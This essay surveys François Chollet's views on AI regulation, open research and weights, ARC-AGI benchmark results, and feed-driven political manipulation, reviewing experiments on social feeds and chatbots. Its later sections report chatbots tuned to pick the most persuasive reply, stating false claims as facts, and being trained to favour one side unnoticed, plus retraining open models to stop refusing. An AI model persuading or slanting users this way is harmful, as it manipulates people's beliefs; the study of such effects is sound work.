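# François Chollet on AI regulation, open-source AI and regulatory capture

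## Who is François Chollet, and how does his view of AI bear on policy?

François Chollet (born 1989) is a French software engineer and AI researcher. He wrote Keras, a widely used tool for building neural networks, and designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, a series of tests that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now use to compare their newest models. His comments on how governments should treat AI draw on a technical opinion he held for most of the past decade, that the leading systems had a great deal of skill but very little intelligence.

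Chollet took an engineering degree at ENSTA Paris in 2012, released Keras as free software in 2015 and joined Google soon afterwards. Keras lets a programmer describe a neural network in a few lines and passes the heavy calculation to another library. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet* describes it as an interface to several such libraries, above all Google's TensorFlow, which later incorporated Keras. In 2019 he published the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* along with the first ARC puzzles. In 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize, a $1 million contest for programs that could solve the puzzles. Entrants must share their methods to win. He left Google in November 2024. Early in 2025 the contest became a non-profit foundation, and he and Knoop announced Ndea, a laboratory where they hope to reach artificial general intelligence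 (AGI) by program synthesis, the automatic writing of small programs that fit a set of examples.

Chollet's record on policy is thin. It consists of a long 2017 essay that deals with policy only by implication, short social media posts, and interview answers. The ARC Prize foundation has been more formal. Its blog index lists recommendations for the US government's AI Action Plan in March 2025 and a statement on the plan that July. The foundation's positions and Knoop's opinions can't be treated as Chollet's own.

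### Terms in the dispute

People who argue about AI rules often use "open" for two different things. Fully open-source AI is AI that anyone may use, study, change and share, with the code and training information released along with the finished model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, releases its OLMo models this way. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), whether or not the developer reveals how it made them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases its models' parameters but not its training data.

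Under licensing, a developer needs government permission before it trains or releases a model, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it governs. For example, owners of taxi permits may press a city to stop issuing new ones, so that a rule that may have begun as a protection for passengers ends up keeping out competitors.

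### The essay of 2017

In "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet attacked an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good had set out in 1965, that a machine slightly better than people at designing machines would design a better one, which would do the same in turn, until machines far surpassed humans. Chollet replied that intelligence is not a quantity inside a brain that an engineer can turn up. He called it "situational" in the summary points that Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. On his account, a brain works as one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and at present the environment sets the limit, so a better brain in the same surroundings would gain little. He also appealed to the no free lunch theorem, a mathematical result by which no problem-solving method beats any other on average over all possible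 problems. Finally, he argued that science already feeds on itself, since discoveries give scientists better tools, yet he thought its progress had stayed roughly linear. A reader's notes, posted as *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, explain that exponential growth in effort can run into exponential bottlenecks, because each step up may demand more intelligence than the one before. Mind Matters (2018) took Chollet's argument to mean that AI will raise human intelligence at the same linear pace as other science.

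The theorem is the weak part of Chollet's case. MIRI, a research institute, had warned of an intelligence explosion for years. Its *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) objected that the real world is far more regular than the average of all conceivable problems, and that human brains do better in it than chimpanzee brains almost everywhere. That seems right. The argument from bottlenecks is harder to dismiss, because it concerns how fast the returns to research fall off, which one would have to measure. It also doesn't depend on how clever any given model is.

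### Stored skill and the ability to learn

*On the Measure of Intelligence* made Chollet's position more precise. Skill, he argued, is how well a system does a task, while intelligence is how efficiently it acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. A traditional chess program can beat every grandmaster but cannot learn draughts. Its programmers supplied its skill, and for other tasks developers can produce skill by training a system on enough examples. High scores on a familiar task are therefore poor evidence of intelligence. The paper's formula averages a ratio over a range of tasks. The numerator is the difficulty of the generalisation, meaning how far the task departs from anything the system has met. The denominator combines the knowledge built into the system and the experience it needed. A child who learns a card game in two rounds scores high on this measure, and a program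 that needs a million rounds scores low even if it ends up the better player.

This is slightly at odds with the 2017 essay, whose summary flatly denied that general intelligence exists. The two are consistent if "general" means as broad as the human range and no broader. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI this way, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

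Chollet classed large language models as stored skill. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that existing methods had reached a plateau. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports a similar view from a later talk, that the pursuit of ever-larger models had blurred the line between memorised skill and general intelligence. His company, Ndea, is trying another approach. The Decoder describes a system that would keep a library of useful abstractions from the problems it solves and build later solutions out of them. Chollet therefore has a business stake in his judgment of current methods, which is one more reason to check it against results.

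### From the judgment to the policy

How does a theory of intelligence turn into an opinion about law? The inference runs roughly like this:

1. An AI could slip out of human control, or set off an explosion in its own abilities, only if it could master situations that nobody had prepared it for.
2. Current models cannot do that to any serious degree. They have stored skill.
3. Making the same models larger adds skill and leaves the gap where it was.
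4. A runaway system therefore waits on at least one discovery that nobody has made, and rules built on the prospect of it are premature: they impose costs now against a machine whose design is unknown.

The second and third steps are Chollet's own views up to 2024. The first step makes them relevant, and the fourth is the conclusion they support, reconstructed here from his premises and not quoted from him. That conclusion applies only to runaway systems. The argument doesn't count against a rule aimed at fraud, because a model with no general intelligence can still help a fraudster.

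The 2017 essay provides a second defence. Even if the second and third steps fail and machines become intelligent in Chollet's sense, the bottleneck argument implies that they would improve at a manageable pace. ARC-AGI scores can test the first defence, but they can hardly test the bottleneck argument.

### The scores, 2024 to 2026

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the original set, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet noted that models took four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o (quoted in Willison, 2024). Specialised programs did better, with a top score of 55.5% in the 2024 contest (ARC Prize, 2024).

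In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7% within the contest's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times the computing power. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles. Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and wrote that all intuitions about AI would need updating. He also wrote that o3 was not AGI, since it still failed some very easy tasks. In another post on Willison's site he stressed that the test had been very simple, and that failing it showed a near-total inability to adapt while passing it showed only some fluid intelligence. Critics might fairly call this a shift of emphasis, because his 2019 paper had offered ARC as a measure of human-like general intelligence.

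It was still a large concession. The second step of the inference was that models could barely adapt at all, and their leading sceptic now said that o3 could. The third step can still be defended on a technicality, because o3 was more than a bigger GPT-4o and worked in a new way, as Chollet had said a successful system would have to. But that defence doesn't help the fourth step, because he had described a plateau in June 2024 and the discovery that got past it was public by December.

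ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, restored the gap for a while after it appeared in March 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 31.1% that November. The year's best contest entry scored 24%, according to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, and the foundation's own review, ARC Prize (2025), held that AGI still needed new ideas. The gap closed in 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 89.2% in June and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page. Yi-Chia Chen won the contest that December with 91.25%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and three other teams passed the 85% mark. Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, more than Gemini 3 Pro had scored on ARC-AGI-2 a year earlier. The two figures come from different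 sets of puzzles, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that Chollet had a point about size.

ARC-AGI-3 moved further from anything a model could have memorised by putting the player in a small game with no instructions and no stated goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the test compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number that people needed on their first try. A score of 100% means matching those people on every level. The Decoder reported in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* that every frontier model scored below 1% at the launch on 25 March 2026. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra followed in early September with two very different scores.

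The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that controls what information it keeps between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The alternative, a "provider adapter", preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Model | Standard harness | Best result listed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
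| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% | Faisal; ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly argues that the fair comparison with Sol's 7.8% is 62.7%. (Chollet gave 66% in a post, but the foundation's table has the lower figure.) The standard harness is the right one for ranking models, but the higher scores arguably matter more for policy, since what acts in the world is a model together with its software, and TNW notes that the adapter uses features open to any of OpenAI's customers. On either figure, the test no longer reveals much of the inability to learn in unfamiliar surroundings that it was built to expose. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

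### What a pass is worth

None of this proves that AGI has arrived, as the people behind the test have said. Lukas Donkers, a game developer on ARC-AGI-3, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a saturated benchmark would not mean AGI, but that an unsolved one was good evidence against it. After Astra's results, ARC Prize said it was not claiming AGI, and Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling it AGI was still missing. The foundation plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, to test whether systems can invent new ideas as well as apply known ones.

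Donkers's logic weakens the case that catastrophe rules are premature. People who held that view could cite the puzzles as evidence while they were unsolved. They no longer can, although no equally firm evidence has emerged for the other side. Invention is also a much harder test than the first puzzles. Commenting on o3 in December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI would be here once nobody could devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Inventing something new is not easy for ordinary people, so a model could fail ARC-AGI-4 and still meet that earlier standard.

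Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), which draws on The Decoder, reports that Chollet found progress twice as fast as he had predicted and now expects AGI sooner, though it gives no year. "Premature" is a claim about timing, and laws take years to draft and pass, so an error that large in his forecast leaves less time to wait. He could still rely on his 2017 bottleneck argument, because a leap in puzzle scores does not show that machines are speeding up their own improvement, which was the subject of his disagreement with Good.

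Neither Pixel Magazine nor TNW reports that Chollet has changed his mind about regulation. Both were covering a benchmark and had no reason to ask, so this is weak evidence that his policy views haven't changed. His public revisions since 2024 concern what the models can do and how soon AGI might come.

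## Why does he want AI research and models to be open?

Chollet argues for openness because he believes AGI needs ideas nobody has had yet. He made this argument to Patel in June 2024, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He said OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years" and gave two causes.

Chollet said in an interview that labs had openly shared all their best results four years earlier, and that OpenAI "single-handedly" changed that. Knoop, who took part in the interview, had just given two examples: OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 gave no technical detail, and Google's paper on Gemini didn't explain how the model handled very long inputs. Knoop added that open sharing had produced the transformer, the network design that language models use.

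The other cause was a fashion for large language models, set off by OpenAI's success, which drew money and people away from other AI research. Chollet called these models an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. He recalled that progress was faster in 2015 and 2016, when by his rough estimate a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, because they explored more directions.

These are separate complaints, because a lab could publish everything and still pull the whole field into language models. They also conflict. If language models lead away from AGI, OpenAI was keeping secret the details of the wrong approach, and publishing them might have drawn even more people to it. Chollet partly answered this when he said that the big labs had tried his ARC puzzles and published nothing because they did badly. Had they reported those failures, other researchers might have noticed the limits of language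 models sooner. But he added that people only publish positive results, and that habit is much older than OpenAI's secrecy.

He offered no calculation for the 5 to 10 years, but the estimate can be checked against when AGI arrives. If the damage began with the GPT-4 paper in March 2023, AGI could have arrived that month at the earliest without the setback. A five-year setback would then mean AGI arrives no sooner than 2028, and a ten-year setback no sooner than 2033. If the damage began with GPT-3 in 2020, those limits become 2025 and 2030. Chollet has since brought his own forecast of AGI forward, which makes the upper end of his range harder to defend.

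### Research, software and weights

In 2024, Chollet regretted the loss of open research, the publication of methods in enough detail for others to build on. His best-known contribution to openness is Keras, free software that made it easy for anyone to try out an idea. That fits his memory of a time when "you could just go and try". But giving away a software tool doesn't commit him to a view on whether a company should release a powerful trained model.

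DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and published a paper on its training method, but did not release the training data. Fortune's *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open source* (2025) still called the model open source. The weights let people run and retrain R1, but without the paper they would have to guess how DeepSeek made it. The paper explains the idea, though using it without the weights takes a great deal of computing power. Chollet's argument is about the supply of ideas, so it supports publishing the paper much more directly than releasing the weights.

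No post or interview has surfaced in which he comments on R1 or Meta's Llama models, or urges companies to release weights. The closest evidence is his suggestion to Patel that the ARC Prize have a separate track, where an entrant could fine-tune one of the largest open-source models and have the organisers run it for a day on a powerful chip. So he considers downloadable models useful to researchers, but that falls short of asking every frontier lab to provide them.

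### The ARC Prize's sharing rule

Knoop, who launched the ARC Prize contest with Chollet, told Patel that it would pay only competitors who put their solution or paper in the public domain, because competitors normally hide their methods from one another. The contest would close in November, the organisers would spend the winter sharing what the leading teams had learned, and the next year's contest would build on that work.

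By 2026 the rule had become stricter. That year's ARC Prize conditions require entrants to release their own code under a licence such as CC0, which gives up nearly all rights in it, before they receive an official score on the private puzzles. Other people's code may carry a more restrictive licence if it allows public sharing. Entries run without internet access on Kaggle, Google's site for data-science contests, so they can't query GPT or Claude.

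That last condition ties open research to open weights, because any language model an entrant uses has to run on the contest's own machines. In the first stage of the ARC-AGI-3 contest, which ended in June 2026, the winning team, Tufa Labs, used Alibaba's Qwen, and the next two teams used Google's Gemma. ARC Prize noted that those two teams had started from an official template built on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the company Chollet blamed for closing the field.

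There is decent evidence that entrants build on each other's work. The ARChitects, who won in 2024, trained their model further on each puzzle's examples when solving it. According to ARC Prize, NVARC, which won in 2025 at a cost of $0.20 a puzzle, combined an improved version of that method with parts of the Tiny Recursive Model, a very small network whose author won that year's top paper award. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) then presented a puzzle solver with no neural network. Alone, the solver scored 13.33% on the public puzzles. Combined with NVARC's published system, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, above NVARC's winning 24% the year before, although the two scores may come from different sets of puzzles.

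The rule kept the highest-scoring team from winning in 2024. MindsAI scored 55.5% but kept its code private, so first place went to the ARChitects, with 53.5%. ARC Prize (2024) conceded that the incentives didn't quite suit well-funded startups, at least seven of which had changed their plans in order to work on the puzzles. The first prize for scores was $25,000, a small sum for a company that thinks it has a valuable method. MindsAI published its code the following year, when it came third.

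| Contest | Teams | Entries | Papers | Best score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,430 | 17,789 | 47 | 55.5% on ARC-AGI-1 | ARC Prize |
| 2025 | 1,455 | 15,154 | 90 | 24% on ARC-AGI-2 | ARC Prize |
| 2026 | 8,466 | 98,208 | 708 | 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2; 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 | Faisal |

The jump in 2026 is hard to credit to sharing alone. The organisers ran two score contests instead of one and offered $2 million, and AI tools had made it far easier to write code and papers (Case and Danger acknowledge help from Claude). The scores are stronger evidence for sharing. Every winning system is public and runs offline, yet the best came within a few points of the leading commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 and within ten on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard harness. The puzzle sets differ, and entrants can tune a system to one test in a way that makers of a general product can't. Still, few people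 in 2024 would have expected the gap to be so small.

Firms that share nothing also benefit, since a public-domain licence lets any company use a winner's code without crediting the winner. In the 2025 review, Knoop expected commercial systems to eventually absorb the kind of improvements the foundation's entrants were publishing. That is not a problem for someone who only wants AGI sooner, but it matters more to anyone who hopes openness will keep the leading labs from pulling further ahead.

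### The foundation's advice to the White House

In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation answered a White House request for ideas on its AI Action Plan. Wagner (2025), in *ARC Prize Foundation Response*, made three recommendations on its behalf:

1. The United States should lead in setting global AI standards, because countries often write such standards into law and China was gaining influence over the bodies that draft them.
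2. The government should set up a hub for AI benchmarking inside an existing agency such as NIST, the federal standards institute. It would coordinate testing, maintain a set of benchmarks and report to Congress on what AI systems can do.
3. It should support independent benchmarking organisations through research partnerships and joint working groups, including groups on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

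All three recommendations are about measurement, and none would require anyone to publish a method or release a model. The submission mentions open source only in passing, mainly in the foundation's promise to keep supporting open-source researchers. The third recommendation would also favour organisations like the foundation. *Benchmarks Matter*, a shorter public version from ARC Prize, adds that American influence over standards should promote open scientific progress, but doesn't explain what that would involve.

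After the plan came out that July, ARC Prize (2025) announced that it included all three recommendations. The statement also praised the plan's support for open source and listed that support among the ideas that "mirror" the March submission, which gives the submission too much credit. It quoted Knoop, who held that a shortage of ideas is holding AGI back and that more openness makes for a stronger "innovation environment". Chollet told Patel something similar, but neither the statement nor the submission quotes him on openness.

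### Trade secrets and the closed labs' progress

Companies have an ordinary reason to keep their research private: a firm earns less from a discovery that rivals can copy at once, and may then pay for fewer discoveries in future. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI later built ChatGPT on it. Knoop pointed out that the field as a whole gained enormously from that paper, but a chief executive might well conclude that Google should have kept it private. Chollet's argument is about what everyone else loses when a lab stops publishing, so it gives the lab itself little reason to start again. A prize that pays for disclosure is a sensible response if the sum is large enough, though in 2024 it wasn't large enough to persuade MindsAI.

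The closed labs' rapid progress after he spoke is a harder problem for Chollet. OpenAI's o3 made a breakthrough on his own puzzles within six months, and GPT-6 Astra had passed 60% on ARC-AGI-3 by September 2026. He can answer that open labs might have got there even sooner, which nobody can test. But he could give that answer whatever the pace of progress, so his estimate is not very informative.

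Chollet's complaint about language models has held up less well than his complaint about secrecy, which doesn't depend on which technology turned out to matter. The systems that beat the puzzles grew out of language models, and in mid-2026 the leading ARC-AGI-3 teams in his own contest used language models to choose moves. Chollet had told Patel that the most promising approach lay between a model's large store of learned patterns and a deep search through possible programs, so he didn't think the stored patterns were useless. Even so, "off-ramp" now looks like the wrong word for a technology that so much of the later progress has used.

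Chollet's argument for openness assumes that faster progress is good. The contest's rules for 2026 list speeding up the discovery of AGI as a goal. A reader who thinks AGI might be catastrophic could accept all of his reasoning, including the ten-year delay, and conclude that OpenAI had accidentally benefited the world by slowing progress. To reject that conclusion, Chollet has to rely on his view that fears of a runaway system are premature, so his argument for openness is only as strong as that view.

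### Weights that nobody can recall

The main safety objection to openness is about releasing a model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse, ban customers and fix faults, but it can't do any of this with copies that other people have downloaded. Those people can also retrain the model to stop refusing, usually for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. If a released model turns out to be good at helping people plan cyberattacks or make pathogens, the developer cannot take it back.

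Defenders of open weights reply that a model should be judged by the danger it adds to what a criminal could already do with a search engine or somebody else's model. They add that outside researchers can examine a downloaded model far more thoroughly than one they reach over the internet, and that users don't have to trust one company with their data or depend on its prices. That seems a sufficient answer for a weak model, but it becomes less reassuring as open models improve, because a developer who misjudges the added danger can't correct the mistake. As with fraud, a model doesn't have to be intelligent in Chollet's sense to help an attacker.

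Neither methods nor weights can be recalled once published, but turning a method into a dangerous model takes chips, data and money, which limits who can do it. Someone can therefore favour open research and still want to decide model by model whether to release weights. Chollet's answer to Patel is consistent with that position.

The two are harder to keep apart in practice. Tufa Labs' prizewinning program gave Qwen a place to write and run code while it played, and little else. The team found that hand-made tools got in the way, and that its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see images. If so, a harness published today may become more capable whenever somebody connects it to a stronger model. That is no great worry in a puzzle game, but it would be for a hacking harness, whose danger would depend heavily on which model weights were free to download.

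### What Ndea publishes

Chollet could act on his own argument through Ndea, since he and Knoop control the company and it is looking for the kind of new idea he says the field lacks. It is unclear whether he will, because Ndea has made no known commitment to publish its methods. The ARC Prize's rule applies only to entrants who want official scores and prizes. Ndea, like any other firm, can use the winners' public-domain code and keep its own improvements private.

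As a startup, Ndea has better excuses for secrecy than OpenAI had, because it is small, larger rivals could copy its work within weeks, and fewer researchers would miss its papers. Yet Knoop told Patel that closed research is a bet that individual labs will make the breakthrough and the wider community won't. Ndea would be making the same bet if it kept its research closed. Keeping unfinished work private for a year or two would barely weaken Chollet's argument, but if Ndea found a missing piece of AGI and kept it to itself, it would be doing what he criticised OpenAI for in 2024.

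## Which harms from AI does he take seriously, and what would he do about them?

Chollet has mentioned harms from AI including mass surveillance and biased algorithms, but manipulation through social media is the one he has explained in detail. In a Twitter thread in March 2018, he argued that Facebook was acquiring the means to control what its users believed, and he asked AI researchers not to help it. He made the same argument in an essay, "What worries me about AI", and returned to it in his 2019 interview with Lex Fridman.

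Chollet worried less about the loss of privacy than about Facebook's use of "digital information consumption as a psychological control vector". He wrote this in a tweet that appears in Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (2018). News had just broken that Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that assisted Donald Trump's election campaign, had improperly acquired information on 50 million Facebook users.

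### The feedback loop

The thread, which Morlock Elloi (2018), in *Please show some conscience*, copied to a mailing list, starts from two trends. People were living more of their lives online, and AI was improving. The trends met in the algorithms that choose what each person sees, and over many years, Chollet argued, that choice gives a platform power over its users' politics. He described the mechanism there and on the Lex Fridman Podcast. It runs roughly like this:

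1. The platform records what a user reads, likes and writes, and estimates the user's current state of mind.
2. It predicts how the user would react to each of the posts it could show next.
3. It shows the post most likely to move the user in the direction its controller wants.
4. It measures the reaction, corrects its estimate and starts again.

Chollet called this a reinforcement learning loop, after the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A program learning a video game processes the screen image, presses a button and checks the score. In Chollet's loop, the user takes the place of the game. A newspaper owner can also slant the news, but can't watch each reader's reaction and print them a different front page an hour later, whereas Facebook could do something similar for two billion people.

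Chollet thought nobody had taken control of the population yet "because we're really bad at AI". Until 2015, he said, the industry's advertising systems ran on logistic regression, a simple statistical method for estimating the chance of an outcome such as a click. Deep learning had begun to reach news feeds and advertising networks only around 2016, and Facebook was investing heavily in it.

He added that the threat did not depend on superintelligence. That fits his wider theory, since a system could be extremely skilled at predicting people's reactions but unable to learn anything else. It also fits his doubts about an intelligence explosion, because steady progress would be enough for the loop to work.

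### The weaknesses it exploits

Chollet compared the mind to a computer system with security holes that nobody can patch. He told Fridman, for example, that people identify with their political beliefs, form their picture of the world from the news they see, grow more confident in an opinion when others approve of it, and hesitate to repeat one that has brought them abuse.

Suppose the controller of a feed wants Ana to stop supporting a new nuclear plant. When she posts in favour of it, the feed shows her post to committed opponents, who attack her, and hides it from friends who would have agreed. A week later she posts a doubt about the plant's cost, which the feed shows to people who share it, and she gets forty likes. Every reply came from a real person and nobody lied to her, yet she now has a false idea of what other people think. Chollet expected someone in her position to hesitate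 before posting the first opinion again, and perhaps to stop believing it.

She might also hold her view more firmly, as people often do under attack. But the system would detect that in her next posts and could try another tactic, so Chollet's argument relies more on measuring her reactions than on any single tactic.

Ana's case assumes a controller with a political aim. Chollet told Fridman that the algorithms of 2019 had no such aim, though a totalitarian government that took over a platform could give them one. They maximised engagement, meaning clicks and reactions, and he thought this was already doing damage. False stories attract more clicks than true ones because their writers can make them as outrageous as they like. This second harm can occur without anyone trying to manipulate people, and evidence for it doesn't prove that anyone can steer a population towards a chosen belief.

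### Letting users set the goal

His remedy was to let users set the algorithm's goals. According to the essay's conclusions, which *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs* reproduces, AI that stands between people and information could be very beneficial if users controlled its objectives, as they do with a search engine. Chollet gave Fridman the example of someone who wants to learn about a subject. The feed would then maximise how much and how fast that person learned, while taking account of accuracy.

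He thought a user who felt manipulated should be able to switch to a different algorithm. He considered a panel of technical controls unrealistic. Likes and dislikes of the kind Spotify collects didn't satisfy him either, because they leave the company in charge of the goal. He also objected to companies steering people towards good opinions, which he called "a very totalitarian mindset".

Fridman pointed out that somebody still has to define learning. He had learned a lot from a documentary about the flat Earth theory, but other viewers might not. Chollet answered that it was "mostly an interface design problem", which seems to dismiss the difficulty too quickly. Software can easily count clicks, but it can't directly observe whether someone has understood something, so whoever builds the feed has to choose a substitute measure. The interface has become easier to design since 2019, because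 a language model can act on a request in ordinary words.

Chollet's proposals were about product design and professional conscience. In the essay, he says technologists are responsible for resisting products that take control away from users. In the thread, he asked people in AI to stay out of Facebook's "research ecosystem". When Fridman asked what people should do, Chollet talked about public awareness and said that platforms should stop maximising engagement alone. He complained that there was very little supervision of the decisions people hand to algorithms, and he was pleased that members of Congress had begun to discuss algorithmic bias. But he didn't ask for a law in either the thread or his answers to Fridman on these harms.

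Chollet admitted, however, that user control was "probably never going to happen". A company that sells advertising loses money if its users choose to spend less time on its site. The loss may be modest. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a feed in time order would lower engagement on average, but raise it in about a third of months. Even so, platforms have little reason to take the risk voluntarily, and a legal duty to offer the choice would be the obvious way to get Chollet's remedy adopted. He hasn't rejected such a duty, and he still lists "steerable recommendation engines" among his interests on his website.

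### Google's employee on Facebook

Chollet had worked at Google since 2015, and VentureBeat advised readers to "consider the source", since Google and Facebook both use AI to choose what people see and compete for the same researchers. The journalist Glenn Greenwald praised the thread but added that Google also exploited AI with very little public oversight. Chollet called the comparison "the laziest kind of thinking". As Nautilus reported, he replied that only Facebook combined an opaque feed with large experiments on users' moods and opinions, an election scandal and "morally bankrupt leadership". He said he had chosen Google deliberately, would leave if he became uncomfortable there, and would have left Facebook in 2017.

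That answers the suggestion of bad faith better than it answers Greenwald. The Verge's *If Facebook controls your mind, so do a lot of other tech companies* (2018) pointed out that recommendations on YouTube, which Google owns, routinely led to extremist videos without anyone intending it. It argued that if only good leadership kept Google or Amazon safe, one bad leader could make either company a menace. It called for regulation, either limits on the use of personal data or laws against opaque algorithms. No reply from Chollet to The Verge has surfaced, but a year later, while still at Google, he applied his argument beyond Facebook, telling Fridman that services such as YouTube and Twitter should let users set the goal.

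The Verge also objected that Chollet had exaggerated how easily people change their minds. It said that Americans got their news from many sources, and that polarisation had grown fastest among the elderly, who used the internet least. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan cited an estimate that one more advertisement changes the partisan vote of about two people in 10,000. The article argued that a false story may fool people easily, but politics is part of who they are, so algorithms are better at reinforcing their beliefs than at turning conservatives into liberals.

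Chollet and The Verge therefore both start from the link between politics and identity. Chollet thought a manipulator could use it, while The Verge thought it protected people against manipulation. Nyhan's figure doesn't settle the matter, because the effect of a single advertisement is weak evidence about the effect of years of exposure to a feed that adjusts to each reader.

### Experiments on feeds

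Better evidence now comes from Twitter, the platform to which Chollet said in 2018 that the threat "almost entirely" did not apply. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied 4,965 active American users in 2023, when the site was becoming X. They randomly assigned users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, surveyed them before and after, and used a browser extension to record what the feeds contained.

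Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Trump unacceptable. The algorithm showed more posts from conservatives and political activists and fewer from traditional news outlets. It did not change which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks the experiment lasted.

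Switching the algorithm off did little. People who had started following conservative activists kept following them, so its influence persisted. This may explain an earlier result that seemed to vindicate Facebook. Costa, writing for Bocconi University, recalls that a study with Meta during the 2020 election found no measurable change in political attitudes when researchers turned Facebook's algorithm off. Nature Asia notes that researchers could not tell from such studies whether the algorithm had already shaped people's views.

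The Verge was roughly right about party loyalty, at least over seven weeks, and Chollet was right that a feed can move opinions. The experiment doesn't show anyone using the loop he describes to push people towards a chosen belief. It also raises a problem for his remedy of user control. A chronological feed is a crude form of that control, and people who were moved to it from the algorithmic feed kept most of the effects. If that holds for other settings, offering users a choice when they join would do more good than offering it five years later.

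### Experiments on chatbots

Chollet told Fridman that algorithms would increasingly become people's interface to the world's information. Chatbots are now such an interface. Hundreds of millions of people talk to them each week, sometimes about politics, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report the largest test of language models' influence in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and measured each person's opinion before and after on a 100-point scale. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by nearly 12 points compared with a control group. In a follow-up to the first experiment, 36% to 42%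 of the effect remained after a month.

One part of the study comes close to Chollet's loop. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial model from August 2024. The commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, so the technique helped most with the kind of model that anyone can download.

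Other results fit his account less well. He had stressed the detailed psychological profile, but giving the models personal information added only 0.43 points on average, though Facebook knows far more about its users than these models did. Supplying plenty of facts and evidence worked better than any other tactic, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. That also contradicts The Verge, which had said that stating facts won't change people's minds. But many of the claims the models presented as facts were wrong, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

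These were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and people can state an opinion in a survey without acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) eases the second worry because it found sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes. A chatbot's developer can train it to favour one side, and the user may never notice, even though the chatbot looks like the tool Chollet wanted because the user tells it what to do.

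### Surveillance, weapons and doom

In February 2026 Chollet praised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for his stand on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had demanded unrestricted use of the company's Claude models, and Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In response, President Trump ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Scientific American reports that OpenAI, xAI and Chollet's former employer, Google, agreed to loosen safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems.

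Chollet has long been concerned about surveillance, and more recently about weapons. He told Fridman that facial recognition and mass tracking let a state identify people and predict their behaviour, and that China was pursuing this aggressively. In both 2018 and 2026 he wanted the people who build AI to refuse to help with harmful uses. But we can't infer from his praise for a company's refusal what he thinks the law should permit, and there is no known post in which he calls for a ban on either use.

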